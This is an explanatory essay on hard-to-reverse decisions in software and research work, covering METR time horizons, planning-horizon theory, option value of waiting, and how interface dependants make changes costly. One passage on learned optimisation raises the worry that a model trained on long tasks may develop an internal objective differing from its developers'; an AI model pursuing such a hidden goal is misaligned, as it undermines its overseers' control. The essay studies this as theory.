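# Hard-to-reverse decisions in software and research tasks, and how often AI agents face them

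## Why a long task need not require thinking far ahead

A commitment is a decision that becomes harder to reverse as work proceeds, or that nobody can reverse. A company makes one when it publishes an interface for outside programmers, because every program that uses the interface has to change if the interface does. A team makes one when it chooses how a database will store its records, and a laboratory makes one when it spends its only week of computer time on a single experiment. A commitment can look fine at first and cause problems much later. The delay is the time between the decision and the first sign of a problem. The reversal cost is the work, money or lost data it would take to undo the decision at a given later time.

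AI systems now do software and research work that takes skilled people hours. Work of that length need not involve many hard-to-reverse decisions, because a task's length usually measures how much work it contains, regardless of the order of its steps or whether they can be undone.

### What the length of a task measures

An AI agent is an AI model plus a scaffold, the program that lets the model run commands, read the results and act again. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one, and usually report the share of tasks an agent solves. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, says in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the tasks in one benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so the benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress before models solve nearly all of them.

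METR's remedy was to rate tasks by human completion time, which is how long a skilled person takes on them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks and over 800 timed human attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts wherever a task had several. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster on a graphics processor. For each agent they then fitted the curve

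p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human completion time, β sets how steeply success falls off, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, it came to about 110 minutes.

METR last revised its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them as continued exponential growth for some capabilities, on a suite with much longer tasks, and weaker performance on work that calls for judgment. Individual estimates are imprecise. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model,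 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human task times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way.

One of the study's main authors later wrote for METR that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and that people misread it as how long an AI can work alone. The fit does not account for why a task takes long. Rein told AXRP that one intuition behind the measure is the number of actions a task requires, though he said this was hard to pin down. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise attributes agents' trouble with long tasks more to difficulty stringing actions together than to lacking the skill for any single step.

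An agent can fail a long task that requires no planning because the task has many steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an uncorrected mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, it completes 300 steps without a mistake in about 5% of attempts. Real agents do not fail at a constant rate, so this is only a sketch, but it fits fairly well with the failures that Kwa and colleagues at METR read through. Of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, they attributed 16 to giving up too early, 7 to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic, and 6 to poor planning or choice of tools. The sample is small, and o1 is now an old model.

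The time a task takes humans is also an uneven and incomplete guide to how hard it is for AI agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including irreversible mistakes, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

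### How far ahead the next step depends on

Lookahead means choosing an action by working out its consequences several steps ahead. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has terms for how much lookahead a problem calls for. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses "planning horizon" to mean how far into the future a planner counts rewards when it picks an action. The planner's designer can set this shorter than the evaluation horizon, the period over which the problem's rewards are counted. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduced the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps a planner must search exhaustively to find the best next action, if it judges the positions at the end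 of the search by playing on at random.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how often a small amount of search is enough. They used a program to enumerate every state of 155 environments, including Atari games and small grid puzzles, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, a very simple player is optimal. For each available action, it computes the average result of taking that action and then playing at random to the end, and it picks the action with the highest average. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments and in only 15 of the other 51.

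With four actions per step and 100 steps, there are about 10^60 possible sequences, and in the worst case a learner has to try a large share of them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove bounds that grow exponentially with the effective horizon instead of the episode length. Four actions over an effective horizon of 5 give about a thousand sequences. In most of their environments, the effective horizon is much shorter than the episode.

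Two cautions apply when extending this result to software. First, the simple player's random play runs to the end of the game, so late rewards still affect its choices, even though it doesn't need to work out a sequence of later moves. Second, the environments are deterministic games with a complete table of states, which no codebase has.

*How long is long enough?* (2024), a scheduling study of when to charge and discharge stored energy, defines the minimum forecast horizon as the shortest planning period that still gives the best decisions for the present, however prices change afterward. When such a period exists, an operator can plan only that far ahead and still make the best decisions, even if the storage system runs forever.

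An agent with a poor model of what comes next may also do better with a short planning horizon than a long one. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with an evaluation horizon of about 100 steps, estimated a model of each from limited data, and planned with those models. The best planning horizon was on average well short of the evaluation horizon, and it lengthened as the data grew. They attribute this to overfitting, because a longer horizon widens the set of policies that could come out best, and a planner with little data is then more likely to choose one that only looks good in its flawed model. They found the same pattern in a game with episodes of hundreds of steps, where an intermediate search depth scored highest and the best depth increased with the number of simulated games. An agent that cannot predict next year's requirements therefore gains little from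 planning its commitments in detail around guesses.

When an agent has an accurate model of its environment, the loss from shallow planning depends on the structure of the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari bound this loss in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, using properties of the rewards, the transitions between states, and the two together. Whether an agent can return to an earlier state depends on the transitions, and this may or may not be possible in a problem of any length.

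### Three hundred steps and three

Suppose an agent has to clear 300 style-checker warnings from a code repository, one at a time. A person would need three minutes for each, or 15 hours in all. Version control keeps every earlier state, and the tests run in seconds after each change. Suppose also that the obvious fix breaks a test one time in ten, and that undoing it and trying another takes three minutes. An agent that always makes the greedy choice, the option that looks best on what it can see at the next step, then loses 300 × 0.1 × 3 = 90 minutes to rework. Perfect foresight would save only those 90 minutes, an average of 18 seconds per warning. If studying each warning in advance takes longer than that, the agent saves time by trying the obvious fix and running the tests.

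In an invented three-step task that would take a person an hour, an agent decides what to save from a test run of a machine, starts the run, and writes a report. Saving hourly averages takes ten minutes less programming than saving every reading, so it is the greedy choice. The machine ships to its buyer straight after the run, so nobody can repeat it. Suppose there is an even chance that the buyer will ask for the highest reading, which the averages do not contain, and that failing to answer would lose the firm the equivalent of 40 hours of work. The greedy choice then saves ten minutes of programming but carries an expected loss of 20 hours.

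The lookahead gain is how many more hours the greedy choice is expected to take than the best choice made with foresight. It is at most an hour and a half for the clean-up and nearly 20 hours for the recording, even though the clean-up is 15 times as long on METR's scale. The gain for the recording depends on how likely the buyer's question is, as well as on the decision being final. If the chance of that question were below 1 in 240, averages would be the better choice, and the decision would be just as final. Judging how much a commitment matters therefore requires estimates of this kind as well as a list of what an agent cannot undo.

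### Why the difference matters: learned search

A benchmark full of clean-ups can show that an agent is persistent and careful over 15 hours, but it gives almost no evidence on whether the agent chooses well when an early choice limits later ones. Training on such tasks also gives a model little reason to learn this skill. That matters for a safety argument about models that learn to search internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) examines when training will produce a model that is itself an optimiser. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through some space according to an objective. The paper gives the example of a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and looks for one that meets its objective. The worry is that this internal objective may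 differ from the one the developers trained the model on.

In the paper's toy model, longer tasks make models that search at run time more likely only if they contain more distinct situations. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation power to spread over N distinct situations, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a model that can apply x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of that total, so each situation receives (P − f(x))/N + x. With made-up numbers, suppose P is 1,000 and 10 bits of run-time search use up 100. For a single situation, training delivers 1,000 bits without search and 910 with it. For 100 situations, each receives 10 bits without search and 19 with it. Hours and steps do not enter the formula, so a long task such as fixing 300 style warnings may need only a dozen rules if the warnings fall into a dozen kinds.

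The paper's other argument, about the complexity of the policy, does involve length, and its example is a maze. Listing every turn through one long maze takes a long description, while a general method for solving any maze takes a short one, so a training process that prefers simple models may arrive at the general method. But a corridor without side passages can be as long as any maze, and walking it takes no search. Search helps in the maze because the right turn now depends on what lies many turns ahead.

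A model can search without looking far ahead. If it weighs several candidate answers to a one-step question, it is searching, and enough variety among the questions could favour that without any commitments. The narrower claim, that training on long tasks will produce models that plan far ahead, requires tasks with a lookahead gain. Hubinger and colleagues offered their conditions as theory, and said that the circumstances in which training produces internal search were very poorly understood.

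Anyone who wants to test that claim, or interpret an agent's score, has to look inside tasks for commitments. In software and research these are mainly of three kinds, which are hard to reverse for different reasons. Decisions about interfaces and architecture become harder to reverse as more code, data, people or outside users come to rely on them, because all of these must change if the decision does. Data schemas set what a system records and in what form, and later work may be unable to restore what nobody saved, as with the machine's peak readings. Experiments draw on a fixed budget of compute, money or laboratory time, so a poor early run takes the place of a better one later.

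## How to tell whether a decision rewards lookahead

A decision can be final without being worth much thought, as when the machine's buyer is very unlikely to ask for the highest reading. Four questions, asked in this order, help to tell whether working out a decision's consequences would pay:

1. How long is the delay?
2. How does the reversal cost grow during the delay?
3. Could anything knowable at the time have told the options apart?
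4. Does a familiar convention already pick the right option?

When the delay is short, there is usually no need to ask anything further. A programmer who passes the wrong arguments to a function finds out from the next test run, before anything else relies on the mistake. Trying and correcting then takes less work than thinking ahead, as it did with the 300 style warnings.

Whether a decision rewards lookahead depends on how hard it will be to reverse when trouble appears. Some decisions may still be easy to reverse after a long delay. A confusing name for an internal function may cause trouble only after two years, but an editing program can then change it everywhere in a minute. Other decisions get harder to reverse with each new dependant, meaning any code, data, person or outside user that relies on the decision. Some become much harder to reverse after a single event, such as a company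 publishing an interface.

If nothing the agent could have known at the time separated the options, the outcome was luck. Suppose a team chooses between two equally popular code libraries, and a year later the volunteers who maintain the chosen one abandon it. Replacing it takes a month, but no amount of thought at the time of the choice would have identified the better library. If one of the two had depended on a single volunteer, the team could have known that and taken it into account. What an agent could have known includes what it could have found out by searching, asking the client or running a small experiment. Reviewers who know how a project ended tend to see warning signs that nobody could have picked out beforehand, so before looking at the outcome, it helps to list what the agent could have known.

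A familiar convention can make lookahead unnecessary even when the stakes are high. A program that records events in local time, without the time zone, works well until its users spread across several countries, and then nobody can tell exactly when the old events happened. The loss is permanent and appears long after the decision, and a careful programmer could have foreseen it. But experienced programmers habitually store times in a single universal standard, and an agent that has learned this habit gets the decision right without considering the consequences.

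### Putting a price on the options

The first three questions come together in an estimate of what each option will cost:

expected cost = build cost + p × min(R, L)

Here p is the probability of trouble, R is the reversal cost when the trouble appears, and L is the cost of living with the decision. The formula takes the smaller of R and L because nobody has to repair a flaw that is worse to fix than to live with. The lookahead gain is the difference between the estimates for the greedy choice and the best option, and it is zero when they are the same option. Both estimates must use only what the agent could know when it chose.

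Suppose an agent has to write a program that imports price lists from a supplier. Option A handles only this supplier's format and takes 2 hours. Option B handles any format and takes 5 hours. The company has a 0.3 probability of later adding a supplier with a different format. By then, other programs will rely on the importer, so reworking option A would take 12 hours, and doing without the second supplier's prices would be worse than spending those 12 hours. Both options pass today's tests, so the greedy choice is A because it takes less time now.

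Option A takes an expected 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.6 hours and option B takes 5, so the lookahead gain is 36 minutes. The options break even when the probability of a second supplier is 0.25, because B's extra 3 hours are a quarter of the 12 hours of rework. At a probability of 0.2, option A takes an expected 4.4 hours and is better.

If rework takes 6 hours instead of 12, option A takes 3.8 hours on average and the greedy choice is right. The second supplier still appears 30% of the time, and the company then spends 8 hours on a job that would have taken 5 with option B. A reader of the project's history will see an early shortcut that took extra work to redo and may count it as a failure to think ahead, even though it was the correct decision given the information available. Counting regretted decisions will therefore overstate how many decisions reward lookahead.

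The work of living with a decision can change the answer just as much. If a clerk could convert the second supplier's lists by hand in 4 hours total, nobody would rework the importer. Option A would then take an expected 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2 hours, no matter how much longer the rework became.

The delay affects R, the time rework takes. With a 0.3 probability of trouble, option B is better only if rework takes more than 10 hours by the time the second supplier appears. If rework would take 1 hour just after the agent finishes option A, and an hour more each week as other programs come to rely on it, then B is better only if the second supplier arrives more than nine weeks later. If the company will add one in about a month or not at all, rework would take about 5 hours, and A is better, with an expected total of 3.5 hours.

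Near the break-even point, a wrong choice loses little time. An agent that chose A in the 12-hour case would lose 36 minutes on average, so it should not spend an hour refining its estimate of the probability. The effort is better spent on decisions where one option takes several times as long as the other, or on finding out what will happen.

### Finding out before committing

Suppose the agent can ask the purchasing department whether a second supplier is coming. Getting an answer takes half an hour, and the answer is always right. The answer is no 70% of the time, and the agent then builds A, which takes 2 hours. The answer is yes the other 30% of the time, and the agent builds B, which takes 5 hours. The expected total time is 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.4 hours.

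| Rework of option A | Build A | Build B | Ask, then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 6 hours | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

A probe is a small step that an agent takes only to get information. Adding a probe to the agent's options raises the gain from lookahead from 0.6 to 2.2 hours in the 12-hour case and from zero to 0.4 hours in the 6-hour case. A greedy agent will skip the probe because half an hour of asking produces no code.

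A correct answer that took no time to get would reduce the expected time to 2.9 hours. The agent should therefore spend at most 2.1 hours getting the information when rework takes 12 hours, and at most 0.9 hours when it takes 6. Answers that are sometimes wrong are worth less. If the purchasing department is right four times in five, the expected time if the agent asks first is about 4.4 hours in the 12-hour case, which is still less than for option B. In the 6-hour case it is 4.0 hours, which is more than for building A without asking. Choosing experiments under a fixed budget also involves deciding how much to spend on information, but each experiment leaves less of the budget for the next.

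The economists Arrow and Fisher reached a similar result in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone and its later consequences are uncertain. They showed that the prospect of learning more gives preservation an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn occur together.

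*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument with two periods. Developing the land now brings a known benefit in the first period and an uncertain gain or loss in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first-period benefit is 2 million, and that the second period brings a gain of 10 million with probability 0.6 or a loss of 10 million with probability 0.4. The expected second-period value is 2 million, so developing now is worth 4 million. An owner who waits without learning anything will develop in the second period and expect 2 million, so developing now looks better. But if the owner will know the outcome by the second period, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 million, because the owner can leave the land alone in the bad case. Learning raises the value of waiting by 4 million, which is the quasi-option value.

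The owner's total gain from the prospect of learning is smaller, at 2 million, because developing immediately would already have brought in 4 million. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise distinguishes option value from the value of information in the whole decision. Some of his conclusions change when the owner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it.

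Fisher and Hanemann say that an irreversible step can still be the right one to take immediately. If development paid 5 million in the first period instead of 2, developing now would be worth 7 million and waiting only 6. They claim that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn will always underestimate the advantage of holding back. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, found the same bias for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk.

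The same reasoning applies to companies. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) based a general account of corporate investment on the option value of waiting for better, though never complete, information. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that learning favours holding back in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

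How the information arrives matters most for software. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, it arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases where only development produces it, as when an oil company has to drill to learn whether a field holds oil. In such cases, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some development, and how much depends on how quickly further drilling stops yielding new information. Asking the purchasing department a question leaves the design open. Learning whether outside programmers will find an interface convenient is more like drilling for oil, because the team may have to let some of them use it to find out. It then makes sense to release the interface to a few users who have agreed that it may change.

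### Two rules of thumb

Many technology companies sort decisions by how easily they can reverse them. In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, called decisions that a company cannot reverse, or can barely reverse, one-way doors, and said they call for slow, careful deliberation. He considered most decisions reversible, called these two-way doors, and wanted small groups or individuals with good judgment to make them quickly. He complained that large organisations use the slow process for both, which makes them timid and leads them to run too few experiments. In the letter for 2016, he added that most decisions need only about 70% of the information one would like to have. The company still used the distinction between one-way and two-way doors in its letter for 2024.

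The rule helps avoid wasted deliberation, but it leaves out most of the factors in the formula. Under the rule, an importer that takes 12 hours to rework and one that takes 6 are both two-way doors, even though the better option differs between them. Some one-way doors deserve little thought because trouble is very unlikely, or because nothing anyone could learn beforehand would favor one option. The rule also treats reversibility as fixed, but an interface that is a two-way door when it has no users is close to a one-way door once it has a thousand, even if nobody makes another decision about it. Classifying such a decision correctly requires predicting who will come to rely on the interface, which is the lookahead the rule was meant to limit.

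Amazon's experience is also a one-sided sample, as Bezos acknowledged in a footnote. Companies that habitually rush through one-way doors fail before they grow large, so large companies mostly have the opposite fault of deliberating too long over reversible decisions.

Another rule tells developers to postpone commitments until the last responsible moment, the point at which failing to decide would eliminate an important alternative. The Lean Construction Institute coined the term, and Mary Poppendieck explains the rule in *Morphing the Mold*, a Dr. Dobb's article adapted from *Lean Software Development*, her book with Tom Poppendieck. In her main example, American carmakers in the 1980s waited for a finished design before they ordered steel for the dies, the large tools that press sheet metal into doors and fenders. Japanese die makers ordered the steel when design began, cut it roughly,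 and left extra metal where they expected changes. Design changes made up 30–50% of the total cost of a die for the American companies and 10–20% for the Japanese companies.

The Japanese die makers settled the rough size of the steel block early, because they knew the car's overall concept would not change after approval, and left the details open. Poppendieck similarly advises software developers to choose the programming language and the main layers of a system at the start, since these might cost 100 times as much to change later, and to defer most other decisions, whose cost of change can rise far less. On her site, Lean Essays (2003), she adds that delaying a decision well is hard work and differs from procrastinating.

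It is hard to know when the last responsible moment has come. The software designer Rebecca Wirfs-Brock wrote in her blog post *Agile Architecture Myths #2* (2011) that she was not good enough at design to recognise it. Code she wrote for one feature could set the pattern for later ones without anyone deciding that it should. Decisions that looked local often affected other people's work, and telling everyone took time. She preferred to decide at the "most responsible moment", which takes into account the colleagues whom a delay would hold up. Sironi's *Lean Tools* (2012) defines the last responsible moment as the point when the harm from delay overtakes the benefit. That is close to Bernanke's rule for investment, and it is just as hard to apply without an estimate of both the harm and the benefit.

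Postponing a decision also helps only if information arrives in the meantime. A team that builds a product over two years hears from customers every week. An agent that works alone through a task in one sitting usually learns nothing by waiting, unless its work on other parts of the task turns something up. It has to seek out information by reading more of the code, asking a question or building a rough version. If it does none of these, it will make the decision by default when it writes its first code.

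### Remembering a good choice or reasoning towards it

Language models learn from a lot of code and from many accounts of software projects that went wrong, so a model might make good early choices by recalling what worked in similar projects, without working out any consequences. This is the most serious objection to treating good early choices as evidence of lookahead, and it applies to much more than simple conventions like the one for storing times. Experienced engineers also rely on remembered patterns, and if a user's project fits the pattern, it makes no difference to the user how the agent arrived at the right design. It does matter when a project looks familiar but its early choices will have unusual consequences later.

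Studies of board games offer some evidence, because researchers can measure both how familiar a position is and how good each move is. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave models 1,500 chess positions in three equal groups: positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, positions reached by 20 random moves, and positions with pieces scattered over the board. The same rules apply to all three groups, but Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the common positions, 8.2% of the randomly played ones and 51.6% of the scattered ones.

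Longer reasoning helped but did not close the gap. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 0.12 pawns per move in the common positions and about 3 pawns in the scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered positions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. They also had no human players for comparison. Legality is the cleaner measure because the procedure for checking it is the same in every position.

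Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, examined whether models use the lookahead they write down. They had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board and analysed the written reasoning of the 14 models that showed it in full. They used another model to convert 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees of the moves and replies considered, then compared ways of predicting the chosen move from the tree. For every model they could analyse, a rule that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that also used the later replies. When the two rules predicted different moves, the first was right 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

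They also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Putting back only the paragraphs on the move and its immediate result reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the paragraphs about later moves lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues studied a single game and note that short-sightedness may be sensible for a model whose predictions become unreliable after a few moves. Jiang and colleagues found the same advantage for short planning horizons in random problems when data were scarce. A short-sighted player can also choose well if it judges the next position well. Someone who has learned that three pieces in a row are dangerous can block them without imagining the next move. A software convention works similarly, because the foresight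 went into forming the rule.

These studies do not show how models make design decisions, and there is much less evidence on software. Software conventions often conflict, so an agent has to work out which to follow. Poppendieck's article includes advice to write only the simplest code that meets today's needs and advice to put whatever is likely to change behind a stable interface. For the importer, the first favours option A and the second favours option B.

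Changing a decision's consequences while leaving everything familiar about it alone can show whether an agent is remembering or reasoning ahead. In the importer task, suppose the chance of a second supplier is 0.4. If rework takes 12 hours, option A takes an expected 6.8 hours and B is better. If rework takes 6 hours, A takes an expected 4.4 hours and is better. An agent that applies a fixed pattern will choose the same option in both versions, while one that works out the consequences will switch. The task should not state the rework time, because the agent could then pass by filling in a formula. Instead, the agent should have to infer the time from how many other programs will use the importer's output, and in what form.

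One such pair is not enough, since an agent may have learned a more detailed pattern, such as building the general version whenever many programs share some code. Some pairs should use projects from unfamiliar or invented fields, with the same structure and required effort under different names. If the agent switches its choice only in the familiar projects, that suggests it is relying on memory, while switching in both is good evidence of reasoning ahead, provided the agent can do the routine programming equally well in each.

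Reading the agent's explanation is a weaker test, because an agent can write several paragraphs about future maintenance after settling on a design for other reasons. The game-playing models similarly wrote about moves that barely affected their choice. Deleting those paragraphs and asking again shows whether the written reasoning mattered, but a model may also look ahead in computation that it never writes out. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly a model's computation on its prompt was related to its later decisions. On a task with an artificial grammar, the relation fell to about a fifth of its initial strength within ten tokens (word fragments). On a path-finding task, it held steady or grew beyond the next token. How far ahead a model computes thus seems to depend partly on what the task demands. Comparing an agent's choices on two tasks with different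 future consequences can reveal the effect of this unwritten computation.

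## Architecture and interface choices: how reversal becomes expensive

An interface is the part of a program that other code uses: the names of its functions, the inputs they accept and the results they return. Architecture is how a system's designers divide it into parts, with rules about which parts may use which. Both kinds of choice become harder to reverse as more code depends on them, especially when some of that code belongs to people the team has never met.

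### How dependants accumulate

Suppose a programmer at an online shop writes a function that returns all the shop's orders in one list. The shop has 200 orders, the function takes an hour to write, and it passes every test. The programmer could instead have returned the orders in pages of 100, with a marker for requesting the next page. The single list works until the shop has two million orders. The list then no longer fits in the computer's memory, and the function has to return pages.

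If only one screen calls the function, a programmer can spend half an hour replacing that call with a loop that fetches the orders page by page. But colleagues also call the function to get orders for sales reports, tax exports and delivery emails. With 40 callers at half an hour each, the change takes 20 hours. Each colleague reasonably reused an existing function, and together they made it hard to change without anyone deciding to.

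The team also has to find every caller, because one it misses may return wrong results without crashing. A sales report that nobody updated would add up only the 100 orders on the first page instead of all two million. In the team's own code, a text search finds nearly all the callers.

A search no longer helps once the shop publishes the function so that suppliers and accountants can call it from their own programs, because the team can't see or edit that code. The team has to offer the paged version beside the old one, announce when the old one will stop working, and keep both running until then. This deprecation period may last a year or more, because the outside users decide when to update their programs.

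Outside users may also rely on behaviour that nobody promised them. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviours. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. Suppose the shop's database happens to return the oldest order first, and an accountant's program reads the first entry to find out when the shop opened. If the paged version starts with the newest order, the program gives the wrong date, even though the documentation never promised a sequence. A team is therefore committed to more behaviour than it has documented, and it often learns what else users rely on only by changing it.

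### Pricing an interface before anyone relies on it

The cost formula from the previous section shows how much the number and kind of callers matter. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the shop will outgrow the whole list, and that the shop could not live with the crashes that would follow. The programmer has three options:

- **Whole list.** This takes 1 hour.
- **Whole list with a helper.** The helper hands the team's own callers one order at a time, so they need not know how it fetched them. This takes 2 hours, and a later switch to pages takes half an hour because only the helper has to change.
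- **Pages with a helper.** This takes 3 hours and needs no later change.

If the shop has published the function, switching later takes the team another 40 hours. The team would spend 16 hours building the second version and writing instructions for outside users, then 2 hours a month for a year maintaining the old version. The table gives the expected hours for each option.

| Callers when the shop outgrows the list | Whole list | Whole list with helper | Pages with helper |
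|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the team's own code | 1.15 | 2.15 | 3 |
| 40 in the team's own code | 7 | 2.15 | 3 |
| 40 in the team's own code, plus unknown outside callers | 19 | 14.15 | 3 |

Returning the whole list is the greedy choice in every row. The lookahead gain is zero with one caller, just under 5 hours with 40, and 16 hours with outside callers. The programmer writes the same function and sees the same tests pass in all three cases. With outside callers, returning pages is better than returning a bare list if the chance of outgrowing the list is above 1 in 30, so a rough estimate of that chance is enough.

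Someone judging a real task can go through the same steps:

1. List the interfaces that the task creates or changes. Include informal ones, such as the layout of a log file that another program reads.
2. Estimate who will rely on each one by the time a change is likely. Counting the callers of similar functions in the same code gives a rough figure. Check above all whether anyone outside the team will be able to use it.
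3. Name the changes that could plausibly come, and give each a rough probability. The client's plans and the project's list of open requests are good places to look.
4. Price each option with the formula.
5. Choose whether to commit, wrap or wait.

Committing to the simplest version makes sense when few things are likely to depend on it or when the options take nearly the same effort. Wrapping means putting a layer such as the helper between a decision and the code that depends on it, and it suits decisions that many parts of the team's own code will rely on. A wrapper protects only against changes that its author foresaw. The helper makes it easy to switch to pages, but it doesn't help if the shop later lets customers split an order between two addresses and every caller expects one. Waiting means keeping an interface private or releasing it only to a few trial users. It makes sense when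 somebody will soon know more, for example when the shop is about to sign a customer with a million orders.

An agent may also choose pages out of habit, because public web interfaces commonly return long lists that way. As with the importer, a paired task can reveal this. The second task could involve a private tool that will never hold more than 200 orders, where adding pages would waste two hours.

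### Do late changes cost far more?

Many programmers would call the example typical, because mistakes become far more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a system. The best-known evidence is a curve in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), based on figures from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs, TRW and GTE. On larger projects, the cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold before delivery. The curve for small projects was flatter.

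Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation of the delayed issue effect to Boehm's book and related papers. They could not check the original data because the companies' studies never published it, and for two of the four sources they could not tell whether "cost" meant hours or money. Of nine studies that another paper listed in support of the effect, only Boehm's book rested on real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

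They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers time their work in minutes and inspect it at every stage. The logs recorded the stage at which developers introduced each defect and the stage at which they removed it. If Boehm's curve were correct, defects that survived more stages would take much longer to fix. The table shows median times from the logs.

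| Where the defect entered | Fixed at an early check | Fixed in late testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Code | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

Menzies and colleagues counted a difference in fix times only if it was significant at 99% confidence and not small. Only one qualified. Planning mistakes took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing, against 8 in the requirements review. The slowest fixes did not show explosive growth either. For requirements defects, the 90th percentile was 42 minutes in review and 126 in system testing, but this difference was not significant because the times varied so widely. The data are therefore strong evidence against a typical hundredfold rise in fix time before delivery, but weaker evidence against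 a twofold or threefold rise.

Defects are a poor proxy for design decisions, though. In these logs, a defect is something that somebody had to change to make the product correct, and the function that returned a whole list was correct when its author wrote it. About a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. The records also stop at delivery, before outside users could rely on the product, and the median project had six people and lasted 61 days, which leaves little time for dependants to accumulate. Even if one defect in 50 took 20 hours to fix, the median and 90th percentile might not reflect it.

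Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may persist for a system's basic architecture. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose overall design may be too expensive to change even if teams can freely revise the software for its lift controls and radar displays. They also cite an earlier report on a missile defence system of a million lines. Design changes there, including architectural ones, took about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests, and the cost of changes rose slowly. Boehm attributed this to the project's early work on removing architectural risk. That is some evidence that the early work helped, but it comes from one project with nothing to compare it to.

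Time alone therefore seems to make a change only a little harder. A mistake in code that nothing else calls takes about as long to fix in December as it would have in March. Someone judging a task should give much more weight to the number of dependants that will accumulate during a delay than to the length of the delay.

### When the dependants are outside users

Researchers can measure what happens after delivery by studying package ecosystems, which are public collections of code libraries that other projects download and build on. A breaking change to a library is one that can stop its users' programs from working. Under a convention called semantic versioning, a library's developers announce a breaking change by raising the first number of its version, for example from 2.6 to 3.0.

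In *Breaking Bad? Semantic Versioning and Impact of Breaking Changes in Maven Central*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2022) examined 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries in the main public collection and 293,817 client projects that used the libraries. About 83% of the upgrades followed semantic versioning. Most breaking changes affected code that no client used, and only 7.9% of clients had code that a breaking change would affect.

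Most published functions are thus easier to change than the library's total number of users suggests, though these figures understate how committed library authors are, for two reasons. The comparison detects functions that disappeared or changed form, but not those that kept their form and began returning results in a different order, as in the accountant's case. Library authors also avoid changes they expect to hurt many users, so the most harmful changes are the least likely to appear in the data.

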